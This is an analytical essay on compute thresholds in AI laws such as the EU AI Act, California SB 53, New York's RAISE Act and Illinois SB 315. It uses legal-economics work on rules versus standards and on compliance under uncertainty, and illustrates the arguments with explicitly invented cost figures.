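# Precision and Vagueness in Compute Thresholds for AI Regulation

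## Compute thresholds and what it means for a legal limit to be precise

A compute threshold is a number of arithmetic operations used in training an AI model, above which the model or its developer becomes subject to legal duties. The European Union sets its threshold at 10^25 operations. California, New York and Illinois set theirs ten times higher, at 10^26. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) attributes the popularity of such thresholds to compute being easy to count and hard to fake. United States export controls on AI chips also use numerical thresholds, but these measure how fast the hardware computes, not how much computation went into a model.

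In all of these laws, the authorities wanted to regulate something hard to define, such as a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, or computing power that would strengthen a rival's armed forces, so they used something countable instead. Only part of each law is countable, though, because a developer over the threshold must typically assess and mitigate catastrophic risk, which has no unit of measurement.

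### What the number counts

During training, a computer runs huge quantities of data through a model and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine what it produces, a little at a time. The work consists mostly of multiplications and additions on numbers with a decimal point, which engineers call floating-point numbers. One such arithmetic step is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train the model, as the relevant law counts them. (Lawyers and engineers still argue over which test runs and later adjustments belong in the total.)

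A total number of operations is different from a chip's speed, which engineers state in operations per second, or FLOP/s. Pistillo and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, compare the total to the distance a car has travelled. Many chips can reach the same total quickly, or a few chips can reach it slowly. For example, 12,000 chips that each sustain 10^15 operations per second together perform 1.2 × 10^19 operations every second, so they reach 10^25 in just under ten days and 10^26 in a little over three months.

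FLOPs, a count of operations, are easily confused with FLOPS, the number of operations per second. Even *Toward a Federal Framework*, a detailed comparison of frontier AI laws from the Washington think tank CSIS, expands "FLOPs" as operations per second, which would make it a measure of hardware speed rather than work done. *(Training) Compute Thresholds* (Heim, 2024) also advises lawmakers to write "operations" without specifying the kind of arithmetic, since training might one day move away from floating-point numbers. The American texts do this by referring to "integer or floating-point operations", while the European one mentions only FLOPs.

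### Why lawmakers chose compute

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 30, 2023, was the first legal instrument to use a compute threshold. It covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and any model trained mainly on biological sequence data with more than 10^23. Developers had to tell the government about current and planned training runs and share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. Owners of very fast computing clusters had a separate duty. According to Heim, as of April 2024 no publicly known model had passed 10^26, and one appeared to have passed the biological threshold, so the main threshold was aimed at future models. President Trump revoked the order when he took office in January 2025, but three state laws now use the 10^26 threshold.

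Heim gives six reasons for using compute, and Pistillo and colleagues give nearly the same list. Heim coauthored the second list, so it is not independent support for the first.

Compute thresholds rest on the claim that compute tracks what a model can do. Researchers have found regular mathematical relationships, called scaling laws, in which a model's error on data it has not seen before falls as training compute grows, provided data and parameters grow to match. The link between lower error and danger is less direct, and Heim calls this part of the case perhaps the most controversial. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that practical abilities improve less smoothly than error falls. Early versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, scored close to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication, and then performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Critics reply that such jumps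 come from the scoring, because a test that gives no marks for a nearly correct sum will show a jump even when the underlying skill grew gradually. Pistillo and colleagues respond that all-or-nothing measures are often the ones that matter, which seems right for something like malicious code, which either runs or does not. But this response weakens the case for the threshold, because if dangerous abilities can appear suddenly, nobody can say in advance whether they will appear above or below 10^26 FLOP.

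The other arguments for using compute are practical. A developer can estimate the total before training begins from the model's design and the amount of data, and has good reason to, because a leading model can tie up tens of thousands of chips. An early estimate is useful because some precautions, such as guarding the unfinished model against theft, only help during training. Outsiders can also check the figure, at least in principle, because a company that rents out computing power can see how much a customer used without looking at the customer's code or data. A compute threshold is also hard to evade, since a developer who halves the compute and keeps the same methods gets a weaker model. By contrast, a developer can arrange a lower score on a benchmark, a standard test of ability, without making the model less capable.

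Training is expensive enough that a high threshold leaves out most universities and start-ups without an explicit exemption. Heim assumed a price of $1.80 an hour for an Nvidia H100, a chip with a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second. At that price and speed, 10^26 operations cost about $50 million in chip time and 10^25 cost about $5 million. Real training runs cost more because they fall well short of peak speed, and staff and failed experiments add to the total.

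Most of these arguments show that compute is a convenient measure, and only its correlation with ability connects it to risk. Being easy to check is not enough, since a limit on the floor area of a developer's data centre would be easy to check too. Both works accept this and conclude that the threshold should serve as a first filter that selects models for closer review, and that the review should determine what happens next. Heim adds that many harms from everyday uses of AI belong under other laws. Better training methods also keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability, so any fixed threshold becomes outdated.

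### Rules, standards and how people respond to them

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. With a rule, such as "Do not exceed 50 kilometres an hour", the legislature decides in advance what the law requires. With a standard, such as "Drive reasonably", a police officer or judge decides afterwards, based on the weather, road and traffic in each case. A law is precise to the extent that a person or firm can tell in advance, from the text, whether it covers their conduct and whether that conduct is lawful. A number does not guarantee precision, since a speed limit helps a driver very little if nobody has agreed how to measure speed.

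A precise limit can still be wrong. A speed limit of 50 is over-inclusive when it catches someone doing 55 on an empty road at dawn, and under-inclusive when it misses someone doing 48 past a school in fog. Similarly, a compute threshold of 10^26 is over-inclusive if it covers an enormous model that can do nothing dangerous, and under-inclusive if it misses a dangerous, much smaller model trained on data about viruses. The lower threshold for biological models in Executive Order 14110 seems meant to address the second problem. California's legislators acknowledged that problem in the findings of SB 53, writing that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, might come to pose significant catastrophic risk and that new legislation might then be necessary.

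Firms can respond to a limit by overcomplying, gaming it or evading it. Overcompliance means taking more precaution than the law requires, or giving up lawful activity to be safe, as when a developer cancels a harmless training run for fear that the limit might cover it. Gaming means lawfully changing a product or process to fall outside a limit while keeping most of what lawmakers meant to restrict. For example, a chipmaker might design a slightly weaker chip for a restricted market. Evasion means breaking a limit and concealing it, such as by smuggling the stronger chip into that market. Inspectors can catch smugglers, but they cannot stop sales of the weaker chip unless the limit changes.

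Unclear legal text blurs the boundary between gaming a limit and breaking it. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export-control agency, issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips. BIS (2026) presented it as a way to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around limits on physical shipments. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), a law firm's alert to clients, notes that the rule also makes contestable assertions about the legal status of earlier remote-access arrangements. The companies had gamed the shipment limits if those arrangements were lawful, but otherwise somebody had been breaking the law, perhaps without knowing it.

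### Trigger and duty

Unlike driving above a speed limit, training a model with more than 10^26 operations breaks no law. The threshold works more like the weight above which a lorry driver needs a special licence. Such a law therefore has a trigger, which determines who is covered, and a duty, which is what those people must then do. Each can be precise or vague.

SB 53 sets precise thresholds for when it applies, but the duties it imposes are mostly vague. Under AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the statute, a frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning by the developer. The heaviest duties fall only on a "large frontier developer", whose gross revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. In most cases, an engineer and an accountant could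 determine whether a developer meets these thresholds.

The large developer must then write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it approaches ten matters, including assessing whether its models could pose a catastrophic risk and "applying mitigations". The statute does not specify which mitigations are enough or how low the risk must be. It defines catastrophic risk partly by numbers, requiring more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. But a court would also have to decide whether the risk is "foreseeable and material" and whether the model would "materially contribute" to the harm.

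Developers must follow their own published frameworks, so a specific promise binds a developer almost like a rule. A materially false statement about keeping that promise is also a violation. A careful lawyer might therefore advise a developer to promise little.

Other duties in the same law are exact. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act follows the Californian text closely, but the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the January bill that rewrote it, sets the ordinary deadline at 72 hours. Applying that deadline can still depend on a standard, because the 72 hours can start when the developer has facts that support a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred.

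California's legislators considered precision, at least for the trigger. SB 53 directs the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027. The department must consider how early a developer can know it is covered, how simple the determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. Heim attributes much the same properties to compute.

Leaving the duty open was partly deliberate. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. Politics also played a part. CSIS found that the most demanding state bills failed while those that mirrored industry practice passed. In 2024, for example, Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, which would have required developers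 to be able to shut a model down completely. CSIS also found that American and foreign frameworks largely agree on the duties (a published safety framework, risk assessment, mitigation) but disagree about which models, companies and harms to cover. Vague wording probably helps with the agreement, because people with very different views of the danger can all accept a duty to "mitigate catastrophic risk" but would not all accept a specific threshold such as 10^25.

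Not all of these laws are in force yet. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Governor Hochul signed the final RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, and Davis Polk's *New York Joins California* gives its effective date as January 1, 2027. Developers can already register, and EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported an enforcement unit in November. Fines run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

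Illinois Governor Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* identifies it as the first US law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the audits and the framework duty begin a year after the rest of the act. All three state laws could still be overridden by Congress. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a federal draft that would override state AI laws and impose on AI firms a duty of care, which is a pure standard.

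| Instrument | Trigger | Main duty | Status, December 2026 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Notify the government of training runs; share red-team results | No longer in force; President Trump revoked it in January 2025 | Exact trigger, fairly exact duty |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | More than 10^25 FLOP creates a presumption of "high impact capabilities"; regulators can also designate smaller models | Notify within two weeks; assess and mitigate systemic risk | In force | Exact number inside an open test; largely vague duty |
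| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; full duties also require revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents within 15 days | In force since January 2026 | Exact trigger, vague framework duty, exact deadline |
| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Same, but report incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect January 1, 2027; registration open | Same as California |
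| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Safety framework, incident reports and annual independent audit | Takes effect January 1, 2027; framework and audits from January 1, 2028 | Exact trigger, vague framework duty that an outside auditor must check |
| US chip export limits | Chips above set performance levels; since November 2026, also data centres that supply large amounts of computing to firms from arms-embargoed countries | Obtain a licence | In force | Exact duty, exact numbers, vague tests of knowledge and use |

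The chip controls nearly reverse the Californian pattern. BIS has been expanding its limits on advanced chips since October 2022, but the duty is still simply to get a licence first. The November 2026 rule, as Morrison Foerster describe it, applies once a data centre provides more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, the export rules' measure of computing speed, to companies based in arms-embargoed countries, including China, or in Macau. The figure is exact, but the exporter needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" that the chips will serve such a data centre. The count also includes "linked" data centres, meaning sites that share resources and balance work between them so that they operate as one. An operator with several sites may not be sure whether it runs one data centre or several. The firm suggests that such operators consider physically separating the computers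 that serve these customers from the rest.

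## What precise rules and vague standards cost to make, follow and enforce

An operator that cannot tell whether two of its sites are "linked" will pay a lawyer for an opinion, and BIS will have to decide any doubtful case that comes up. BIS could have avoided some of this by defining linked sites in more detail, but its staff would then have had more to research and debate before publishing the rule. Much of the economic writing on legal drafting is about who works out what the law requires and how often they have to repeat that work.

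Ehrlich and Posner (1974), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking*, treated the wording of laws as a problem of costs and benefits. Diver, in *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983), loosely adapted their list of costs to the rules that government agencies write.

### What makes a rule precise

Diver, a law professor at Boston University, took his main example from aviation. The Federal Aviation Administration, the US aviation regulator, barred pilots from flying commercial airliners after they turned 60. Diver supposed that the purpose was to retire pilots once the accidents they might cause would cost society more than finding and training replacements. He compared the age limit with two alternatives. One would bar any pilot who "poses an unreasonable risk of an accident". The other would use tables that combine age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and other factors,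 and would disqualify pilots with certain combinations.

He judged these versions on three qualities. A rule is transparent if everyone concerned understands its words the same way, accessible if people can apply it to a real case without much trouble, and congruent if the results match its purpose. The rule that grounds pilots at 60 is transparent and easy to apply, but it grounds many safe pilots and may let a few dangerous ones keep flying until that age. "Unreasonable risk" sounds closer to the purpose, but two examiners could disagree about the same pilot. The tables might be clear and accurate but would be hard to apply. A rule is precise if it is transparent and accessible, whether or not it is congruent.

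A threshold of 10^26 operations resembles the birthday rule, and a ban on models that pose an unreasonable risk would resemble the vague one. An AI version of the tables would combine compute with the kind of training data, scores on a set of tests, and perhaps the number of users.

Diver doubted that a compromise could escape the trade-off. A regulator that keeps the birthday rule but exempts fit pilots has to say who is fit. "Reasonably healthy" is vague, while a requirement to lift 150 pounds and run five miles in 40 minutes is clear but has little to do with flying. Adding a list of relevant factors to a vague standard doesn't help much either if nobody defines the factors or says how much weight each one gets. The ten matters that a California developer must address in its safety framework are largely a list of this kind.

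Diver also warned against judging a rule by its words alone. If everyone in aviation took "unreasonable risk" to mean "older than 60", the vague version would be as transparent as the birthday rule. "Mitigating catastrophic risk" could become similarly transparent if developers and regulators came to agree on which tests and safeguards it involves.

Diver sketched an experiment in which researchers would ask a sample of the people subject to a rule to apply it to hypothetical cases. The share of answers that match what the rulemaker wanted would measure congruence, the agreement among respondents would measure transparency, and the time or money they spent would measure accessibility. He thought these measures would be expensive and imperfect. They should at least be cheaper to collect from the compliance staff of a few AI developers than from a country's airline pilots.

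### When a rule pays for itself

The best-known comparison is *Rules Versus Standards* by Louis Kaplow (1992), a Harvard law professor. It examines what it costs to settle the content of the law before people act rather than afterwards. Officials who write a rule must work out the right conduct in advance. Officials who write a standard can skip most of that work, but every firm has to do it before acting, and a court or agency has to do it again in every disputed case.

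Suppose that the rule costs D dollars more to write than the standard, and that it saves S dollars a year for each covered firm, counting both the firm's costs and the government's. With N covered firms and a rule that lasts T years, the rule is cheaper overall when

S × N × T > D,

so the number of firms at which it breaks even is D ÷ (S × T).

The following figures are invented. Suppose a law requires AI developers to test their models for dangerous abilities before release. The agency could write "test adequately", or spend $20 million more on experts, trial runs and consultation to specify the tests. Under the vague wording, each developer spends $2 million a year on advice and has a one-in-ten chance each year of a dispute that costs the two sides a total of $6 million, for an expected cost of $2.6 million a year. Under the specified tests, advice costs $200,000 a year and the chance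 of a dispute, which would cost $5 million, is one in fifty, for an expected cost of $300,000 a year. Specifying the tests therefore saves $2.3 million a year per developer.

If the rule lasts four years, it saves $9.2 million per developer and pays for itself with about 2.2 developers. If the agency has to rewrite it from scratch every year, it needs about 8.7. The same numbers also give the time a rule must survive to be worth writing:

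| Covered developers | How long the rule must last to break even |
|---|---|
| 3 | About 2.9 years |
| 6 | About 1.4 years |
| 9 | Just under a year |
| 50 | About two months |

The pace of AI affects T. A test that separated dangerous models from harmless ones one year may be useless the next, once all new models pass it or all fail it. Lawmakers also revise compute thresholds, but this may only mean changing one number.

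Frequent, similar conduct favours rules, as with speed limits, because N × T is large and one piece of drafting settles many cases. Rare and varied conduct favours standards because a rule's drafting cost would be spread over fewer cases. That cost would also be higher, since drafters would have to think through many situations that may never arise, while a court applying a standard only has to consider those that do.

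Yearly rewrites are less of a problem if each one is cheap. Suppose the first version still costs an extra $20 million but each of three yearly updates costs only $5 million. The four-year total is then $35 million, and the rule breaks even with about 3.8 developers instead of 8.7. So it matters whether an agency can replace one outdated test without reopening the rest of the rule. Diver noted that amending a rule is costly and that society bears the losses from the old version until the change takes effect. He also thought that people subject to arbitrary rules would keep requesting exceptions, and that processing the requests could use up much of the money a clear rule saved.

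The comparison so far assumes that both versions lead to equally good conduct. Dropping that assumption means subtracting from S the yearly harm per firm, E, that comes from the rule's poorer fit with its purpose. The rule is then worthwhile only if (S − E) × N × T is greater than D. In a field with catastrophic risks, E could be larger than S. Suppose developers who merely followed the listed tests were a quarter of a percentage point more likely each year to cause a billion-dollar accident, roughly the scale at which California's law treats property damage as catastrophic. The expected loss would be $2.5 million a year per developer, which is more than the $2.3 million saved, so the rule would not be worthwhile for any number of developers.

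E can also be negative, because firms and officials may misread a vague standard. Diver wrote that more transparency may replace errors of misapplication, where people misunderstand a sensible but vague standard, with errors of misspecification, where the drafter chose the wrong line. Nobody has a good estimate of either error for frontier AI, so the formula is more useful for seeing which facts matter than for computing an answer.

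Kaplow argued that critics often blame rules for errors that really come from simplicity. A police officer who enforces "drive reasonably" by checking only the speedometer will make the same mistakes as one who enforces a speed limit, and a rule with many conditions can fit its purpose well. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 1997), an encyclopedia entry, treats the precision of law separately from the choice between rules and standards, and adds that more complex law can discourage manipulation. For example, a chip limit on one number leaves a designer free to improve everything else, while a limit on several leaves less room.

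Kaplow's other main point is that people are more likely to follow the law when they can find out cheaply how it applies to them. This matters a great deal for drivers, who don't hire a lawyer before a trip. It probably matters much less for companies with legal departments, which will take advice whether the law is vague or clear. The advice is also not a large expense for them. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, estimate that training a model at the 10^26 threshold cost roughly $100 million in 2023, when policy writers proposed that threshold. The hypothetical saving of $2.3 million is about 2 per cent of the cost of one such run.

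### A field with few, wealthy and expert firms

N is small for frontier AI, which favours standards, but it is larger for some parts of a law than for others. Every company that trains or heavily modifies a large model has to find out whether it is over the compute threshold, while only the few above it have to work out what the duties mean. The threshold is also easier to draft. Once lawmakers have chosen a number, they only have to write it down, whereas listing the mitigations that are good enough would take knowledge that nobody fully has yet. Both differences favour an exact trigger and a vaguer duty, which is the usual pattern in the state laws.

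Diver similarly observed that everyone in an industry has to understand what the law forbids, but only a few officials have to work out how large the penalty for a violation should be, and only for the firms they catch, so lawmakers can leave penalties vague without creating much extra work. He added that many regulators think vague penalties deter better than exact ones when the actual penalties are modest. New York's penalties are both vague and modest, since the law sets only a maximum fine, and the $1 million cap for a first violation is less than 0.2 per cent of the yearly revenue of any company large enough to have the full duties.

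Some features of the field favour rules, including the need for outsiders to check what developers are doing. Diver expected exact wording where violations are easy to hide, as with overfishing or the careless transport of dangerous chemicals. Training runs happen on private computers, but the number of operations at least leaves traces in a cloud provider's records. An outsider who wants to know whether a developer's mitigations were adequate must first argue about what "adequate" means.

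A developer arranges chips, electricity and buildings years before it trains the model that will use them. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, point out that firms must be able to tell whether a law applies before they have to comply with it, which may be before training starts. Abilities can appear unexpectedly during training, so it makes little sense to impose a pre-training duty only on models with a certain ability.

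Large firms seem to value this kind of certainty highly. According to Baker and Raskolnikov's *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, big, well-advised corporations lobby agencies to clarify vague standards and will accept less favourable rules if the rules are clear. If so, the invented $2.3 million understates the benefit of a rule, because it includes spending on lawyers and disputes but not the value of being able to plan. It also doesn't account for the way uncertainty can lead firms to take too much or too little precaution.

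Agencies with huge caseloads and many inspectors, such as the US workplace and mine safety regulators, use detailed penalty standards partly to control their own staff. This common reason for precision mostly does not apply to a regulator of a few AI developers, because its most senior people could read every file.

The strongest reason for standards is that developers know more than officials. An agency that writes a rule has to learn what the developers' engineers already know, and then keep that knowledge current. Under a standard, each developer can use what it knows about its own model.

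Firms also differ. In Diver's example, the harm from the same discharge of pollution varies from stream to stream and the cost of preventing it varies from industry to industry, so he expected sensible regulators to prefer flexible or intricate formulas. Similarly, a developer that publishes its model for anyone to download cannot use the same safeguards as one that keeps the model on its own servers and can watch for misuse. A single list of required safeguards would be too strict for one and too loose for the other, or impossible to follow. These differences are probably the best argument for vagueness, and the argument would hold even if drafting were free, as long as officials did not know enough to write a separate rule for each kind of firm.

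Diver, drawing on Ehrlich and Posner, expected groups that make rules together, such as legislatures, to prefer open-ended wording because every exact line gives members something more to disagree about. He expected agreement to be harder in larger groups and in groups whose members' values are further apart. He thought the preference would be especially strong when fewer people take part in filling in the details later. A state legislature is in roughly this position when it requires a "framework" and leaves a small office to decide whether the framework is adequate.

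He also expected the rules for granting licences to be worded more vaguely than outright prohibitions, because an official who grants a licence has to predict what the applicant will do. In chip export controls, an exporter can look up whether a chip is fast enough to need a licence, but the official who decides on the application has to predict what the buyer will use the chip for.

Standards have a weakness that Kaplow's model leaves out because it assumes that everyone knows what precautions cost. An AI developer knows its own costs far better than a court does, so it can exaggerate them when it argues that a precaution would have been unreasonable. The problem is worse when there are few developers, because if there are only five and none of them runs a certain test, a court may well conclude that careful developers do not run it.

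### Starting with principles

Schuett and colleagues apply this literature to frontier AI models, using "principle" for what Kaplow calls a standard. For example, "Frontier AI systems should be safe and secure" is a principle, while a requirement to fine-tune models with human feedback, or to test them by a named protocol, is a rule. They see a spectrum between the two, and requirements in the same law can fall at different points on it. Their list of advantages and drawbacks is close to Diver's, but they add that specific rules can lead to box-ticking, where a company meets the listed requirements and stops thinking about the danger.

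They advise governments to begin mainly with principles, though some requirements could be rules from the start. Regulators and outside parties should watch closely how developers apply the principles, and governments should urgently hire and train people to do it. Over time the law should probably become more rule-based. Compute thresholds serve as a first filter in this scheme, for much the same reasons Heim gives.

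The advice rests on seven assumptions, and according to the chapter, anyone who rejects them might prefer more rules. Most of the assumptions are easy to restate in Kaplow's terms. If the risks are poorly understood and change quickly, many safety practices are new, and regulators lack expertise and information, then a rule is expensive to write and soon out of date. If developers are best placed to improve safety practices and can handle regulatory uncertainty, then a standard costs relatively little to follow.

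Schuett and colleagues also assume that developers' incentives differ from the public interest. Taken alone, this is a reason to distrust vague law, because a company that wants to spend less on safety will interpret "adequate" loosely. They respond by asking for close oversight. But oversight is one of the recurring costs of a standard, and they accept that principles cost more to enforce. An agency that lacks the staff to write good rules may also be unable to judge the safety work of five companies.

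A lot depends on the remaining assumption, that regulators are better at assessing a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. This seems plausible for ordinary testing, since a competent reviewer can notice a gap in someone else's testing programme without being able to design a complete one. It seems less plausible for disasters that have never happened, because neither the developer nor the reviewer has any failures to learn from.

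The formula also supports the advice to move towards rules later. Once developers have found out which safeguards work, an agency can copy them into a rule, which lowers D. T also rises if practices settle down, but they may not. If each new generation of models makes the previous tests obsolete, a regulator in ten years may know much more than today's and still be unable to write a rule that lasts.

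### What changes if AI does the compliance work

O'Keefe and Frazier, who say they are generally on opposite sides of the argument over how much to regulate AI, agree that AI will make regulation cheaper through what they call automated compliance. Their paper, published by the legal research institute LawAI, begins with how large the costs of regulation can be. California estimated that businesses would spend about $55 billion on initial compliance with its consumer privacy act, and the paper cites an estimate that the average US firm spends 1.34 per cent of its labour costs on regulatory tasks. O'Keefe and Frazier distinguish administrative costs, such as paperwork, from substantive ones, such as redesigning a product. Firms also lose whatever they would have earned by using the money and staff elsewhere.

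AI agents could do much of this work. O'Keefe and Frazier's examples include attacking a model to find its weaknesses, running safety tests, and much of the cybersecurity that protects a model from theft. Agents could also track changes in the law, turn them into internal procedures, file transparency reports and write to regulators. They could not physically guard a data centre. O'Keefe and Frazier expect larger costs to remain than does the law professor Paul Ohm, who has argued that compliance costs will fall close to zero.

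AI's effect on the choice between rules and standards depends on which costs fall. In the invented example, if AI cuts the cost of advice and disputes to a fifth under both kinds of law, the rule saves only $460,000 a year per developer and needs about 10.9 developers to break even over four years, instead of 2.2. Vague law becomes a much smaller burden on developers. If AI also makes the models change so fast that the rule lasts only a year, the rule needs about 43 developers, which is surely more than a frontier law would cover. But if agencies also use AI to cut their drafting costs to a fifth, the four-year figure returns to 2.2. The balance therefore depends partly on whether companies or governments automate faster. O'Keefe and Frazier want regulators to automate their own work as well.

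AI is unlikely to cut the costs of rules and standards equally, though. An AI agent can search a rule of any length and find the clause that applies. Under a standard, no court or agency may have decided the point yet, so the agent can only predict the answer, and an industry with a handful of firms will have few past cases to learn from. AI should therefore help most with law that is exact but complicated, like Diver's tables for pilots. The tables' drawback was that they were troublesome to use, which an agent could fix. If Kaplow is right that complexity discourages manipulation, such rules would also be harder to game than a single number.

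O'Keefe and Frazier propose an "automatability trigger", which would let lawmakers pass a regulation now but have it take effect only once AI has brought the cost of complying below a set level. This would reduce the danger of regulating too early, and it would help start-ups, which find fixed compliance costs harder to bear than large firms do. The trigger would be much harder to measure than a compute threshold, though it would look as exact. Engineers can count operations, but somebody would have to estimate the cost of complying with a law that nobody yet has to obey. They would probably ask the companies, and a company that wanted to delay the law would have reason to give a high figure.

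## How uncertainty about a limit makes firms comply too much or too little

Legal advice rarely settles exactly what a vague duty requires. A developer that has paid for an opinion on what counts as adequate mitigation still has to decide how much to do, and a regulator may later disagree. In the comparison of rules and standards based on Kaplow's work, this doubt was mainly an expense, but it also changes what firms do. Some go well beyond what the law requires, and others decide that trying to comply isn't worth the money.

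The standard account of when uncertainty makes firms comply too much or too little dates from the 1980s. *Some Effects of Uncertainty on Compliance with Legal Standards* (Craswell and Calfee, 1984) was written for lawyers. *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985), a working paper from the economics bureau of the US Federal Trade Commission, set out the mathematics. A journal version followed in 1986.

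### A firm that has to guess

One of their examples is a railway whose engines throw sparks that can set fire to nearby fields. The railway can run fewer trains or spend more on spark arresters, and a court will decide afterwards whether it did enough. When the railway chooses, it has only a rough idea of how much the court will require.

Uncertainty gives the railway reasons to take both less care and more. It might escape liability even if it takes little care, so some of its spending on precaution may prove unnecessary for avoiding liability. But each extra precaution also lowers its chance of having to pay at all. Suppose the railway must pay for all the fire damage if the court finds against it, and it is already taking the level of care that is best for society. Its incentive to take less care is the chance of escaping liability times the harm that a little more care would prevent.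 Its incentive to take more care is the drop in the chance of liability from a little more care times the total damage. If the second product is larger, the railway overcomplies. If the first is larger, it undercomplies, meaning that it takes too little care.

According to Calfee and Craswell, earlier models of deterrence mostly overlooked the temptation to do more than the law requires. Those models dealt with choices such as whether to commit murder, where nobody can overcomply, and they assumed that the chance of punishment depended on the police rather than on how bad the conduct was.

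### The effect of a wider spread

Take an invented firm that pays 1 for each unit of precaution and faces a penalty of 500 if a regulator finds that it took too little. The firm thinks the required level is probably somewhere near 100, and its beliefs follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on that figure. The spread is the standard deviation of the curve. With a spread of 20, the firm sees about a two-thirds chance that the true requirement lies between 80 and 120. If it takes x units of precaution, it expects to pay

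x + 500 × (chance that the requirement is above x),

and it picks the x that makes this total smallest.

A firm that knew the limit was 100 would take 100 units of precaution. If its estimate of the limit is instead centered on 100 with a spread of 20, stopping at 100 leaves it with an even chance of a penalty. One more unit costs 1 and lowers that chance by about two percentage points, which cuts the expected penalty by about 10. At 120 units, another unit still cuts it by about 6. The firm keeps adding precaution until one more unit saves only 1, at about 143 units.

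| Spread of the firm's beliefs | Precaution it takes | Chance of a penalty | Precaution plus expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (limit known) | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 5 | About 114 | 0.3% | 115 |
| 20 | About 143 | 1.6% | 151 |
| 100 | About 218 | 12% | 278 |
| 200 | None | 69% | 346 |

The firm always expects the legal limit to be 100 on average, yet it goes above 100 in every row where it is unsure but still tries to comply. Leaving a margin is sensible because a firm that falls just short pays 500, while a firm that does one unit too many wastes 1. Calfee and Craswell showed that a court's errors can cause overcompliance even when they are balanced. An older view, which they trace to a textbook by Richard Posner, was that errors affect conduct only if they lean one way.

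With a spread of 200, the margin becomes too expensive. Even where it helps most, a unit of precaution lowers the chance of a penalty by only a fifth of a percentage point, which is worth slightly less than the unit costs. The firm also thinks there is a 31 per cent chance that the regulator will require nothing, so it takes no precautions. The decision is close, because the firm's expected total cost is 346 with no precautions and 350 with 100 units.

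The sudden collapse comes partly from assuming that every unit costs the same. If each unit costs a little more than the last, with the hundredth still costing 1, the firm takes about 163 units at a spread of 100, almost exactly 100 at a spread of 200, and about 49 at a spread of 400. Under either cost assumption, moderate vagueness produces overcompliance and extreme vagueness can produce undercompliance.

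### The size and shape of the penalty

The size of the penalty matters as much as the vagueness of the limit. At a spread of 20, the firm takes 143 units if the penalty is 500 and about 130 if it is 150. If the penalty is 125, the firm takes none, although it would have obeyed a known limit of 100 because obeying would have cost less than the penalty. With a penalty of 5,000, even the firm with a spread of 200 takes about 529 units.

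A firm that cares only about the fine will never spend more than the fine on precaution. New York's $1 million cap for a first violation is tiny compared with the cost of a frontier training run. If fines were the only thing at stake, developers would have much more reason to ignore a vague New York duty than to overcomply with it. But they also have to worry about lawsuits, customers and future legislation, which could matter far more. Nobody has measured how much these matter, so it is unclear whether a given developer will comply too much or too little.

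Calfee and Craswell also found that how a penalty starts makes a large difference. In the example, the penalty jumps from nothing to 500 as soon as a firm falls short. If the firm instead paid 2 for each unit of shortfall, it would stop adding precaution when the chance of a shortfall fell to one-half, because another unit would then save 1 in fines on average, which is what it costs. That point is 100 whatever the spread, so the distortion disappears. If the fine were only 1 per unit, the firm would take as little precaution as it could, because there would always be some chance that a unit was unnecessary.

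A regulator can't measure "mitigating catastrophic risk" in units, but it can impose small fines for narrow failures to comply and large ones for flagrant breaches. New York's act leaves room for this. Developers would have to believe that the state will use its discretion this way, though, and they have little evidence of that because the law has no enforcement record.

Baker and Raskolnikov argue that regulators with limited resources tend to pursue egregious violations, which are easier to prove and may bring in more money. They argue that this makes uncertainty costly for firms even when it hardly changes their conduct. A firm that complies by a wide margin gets no reward for it, but a firm that exceeds the limit by a wide margin pays more than one that exceeds it slightly. Wider uncertainty makes both wide margins more likely, but only the violations affect what a firm pays, so its expected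 payment rises. The last column of the table shows the same effect. A firm facing a spread of 20 expects to pay 50% more than one that knows the limit, which helps explain why large companies lobby for clear rules.

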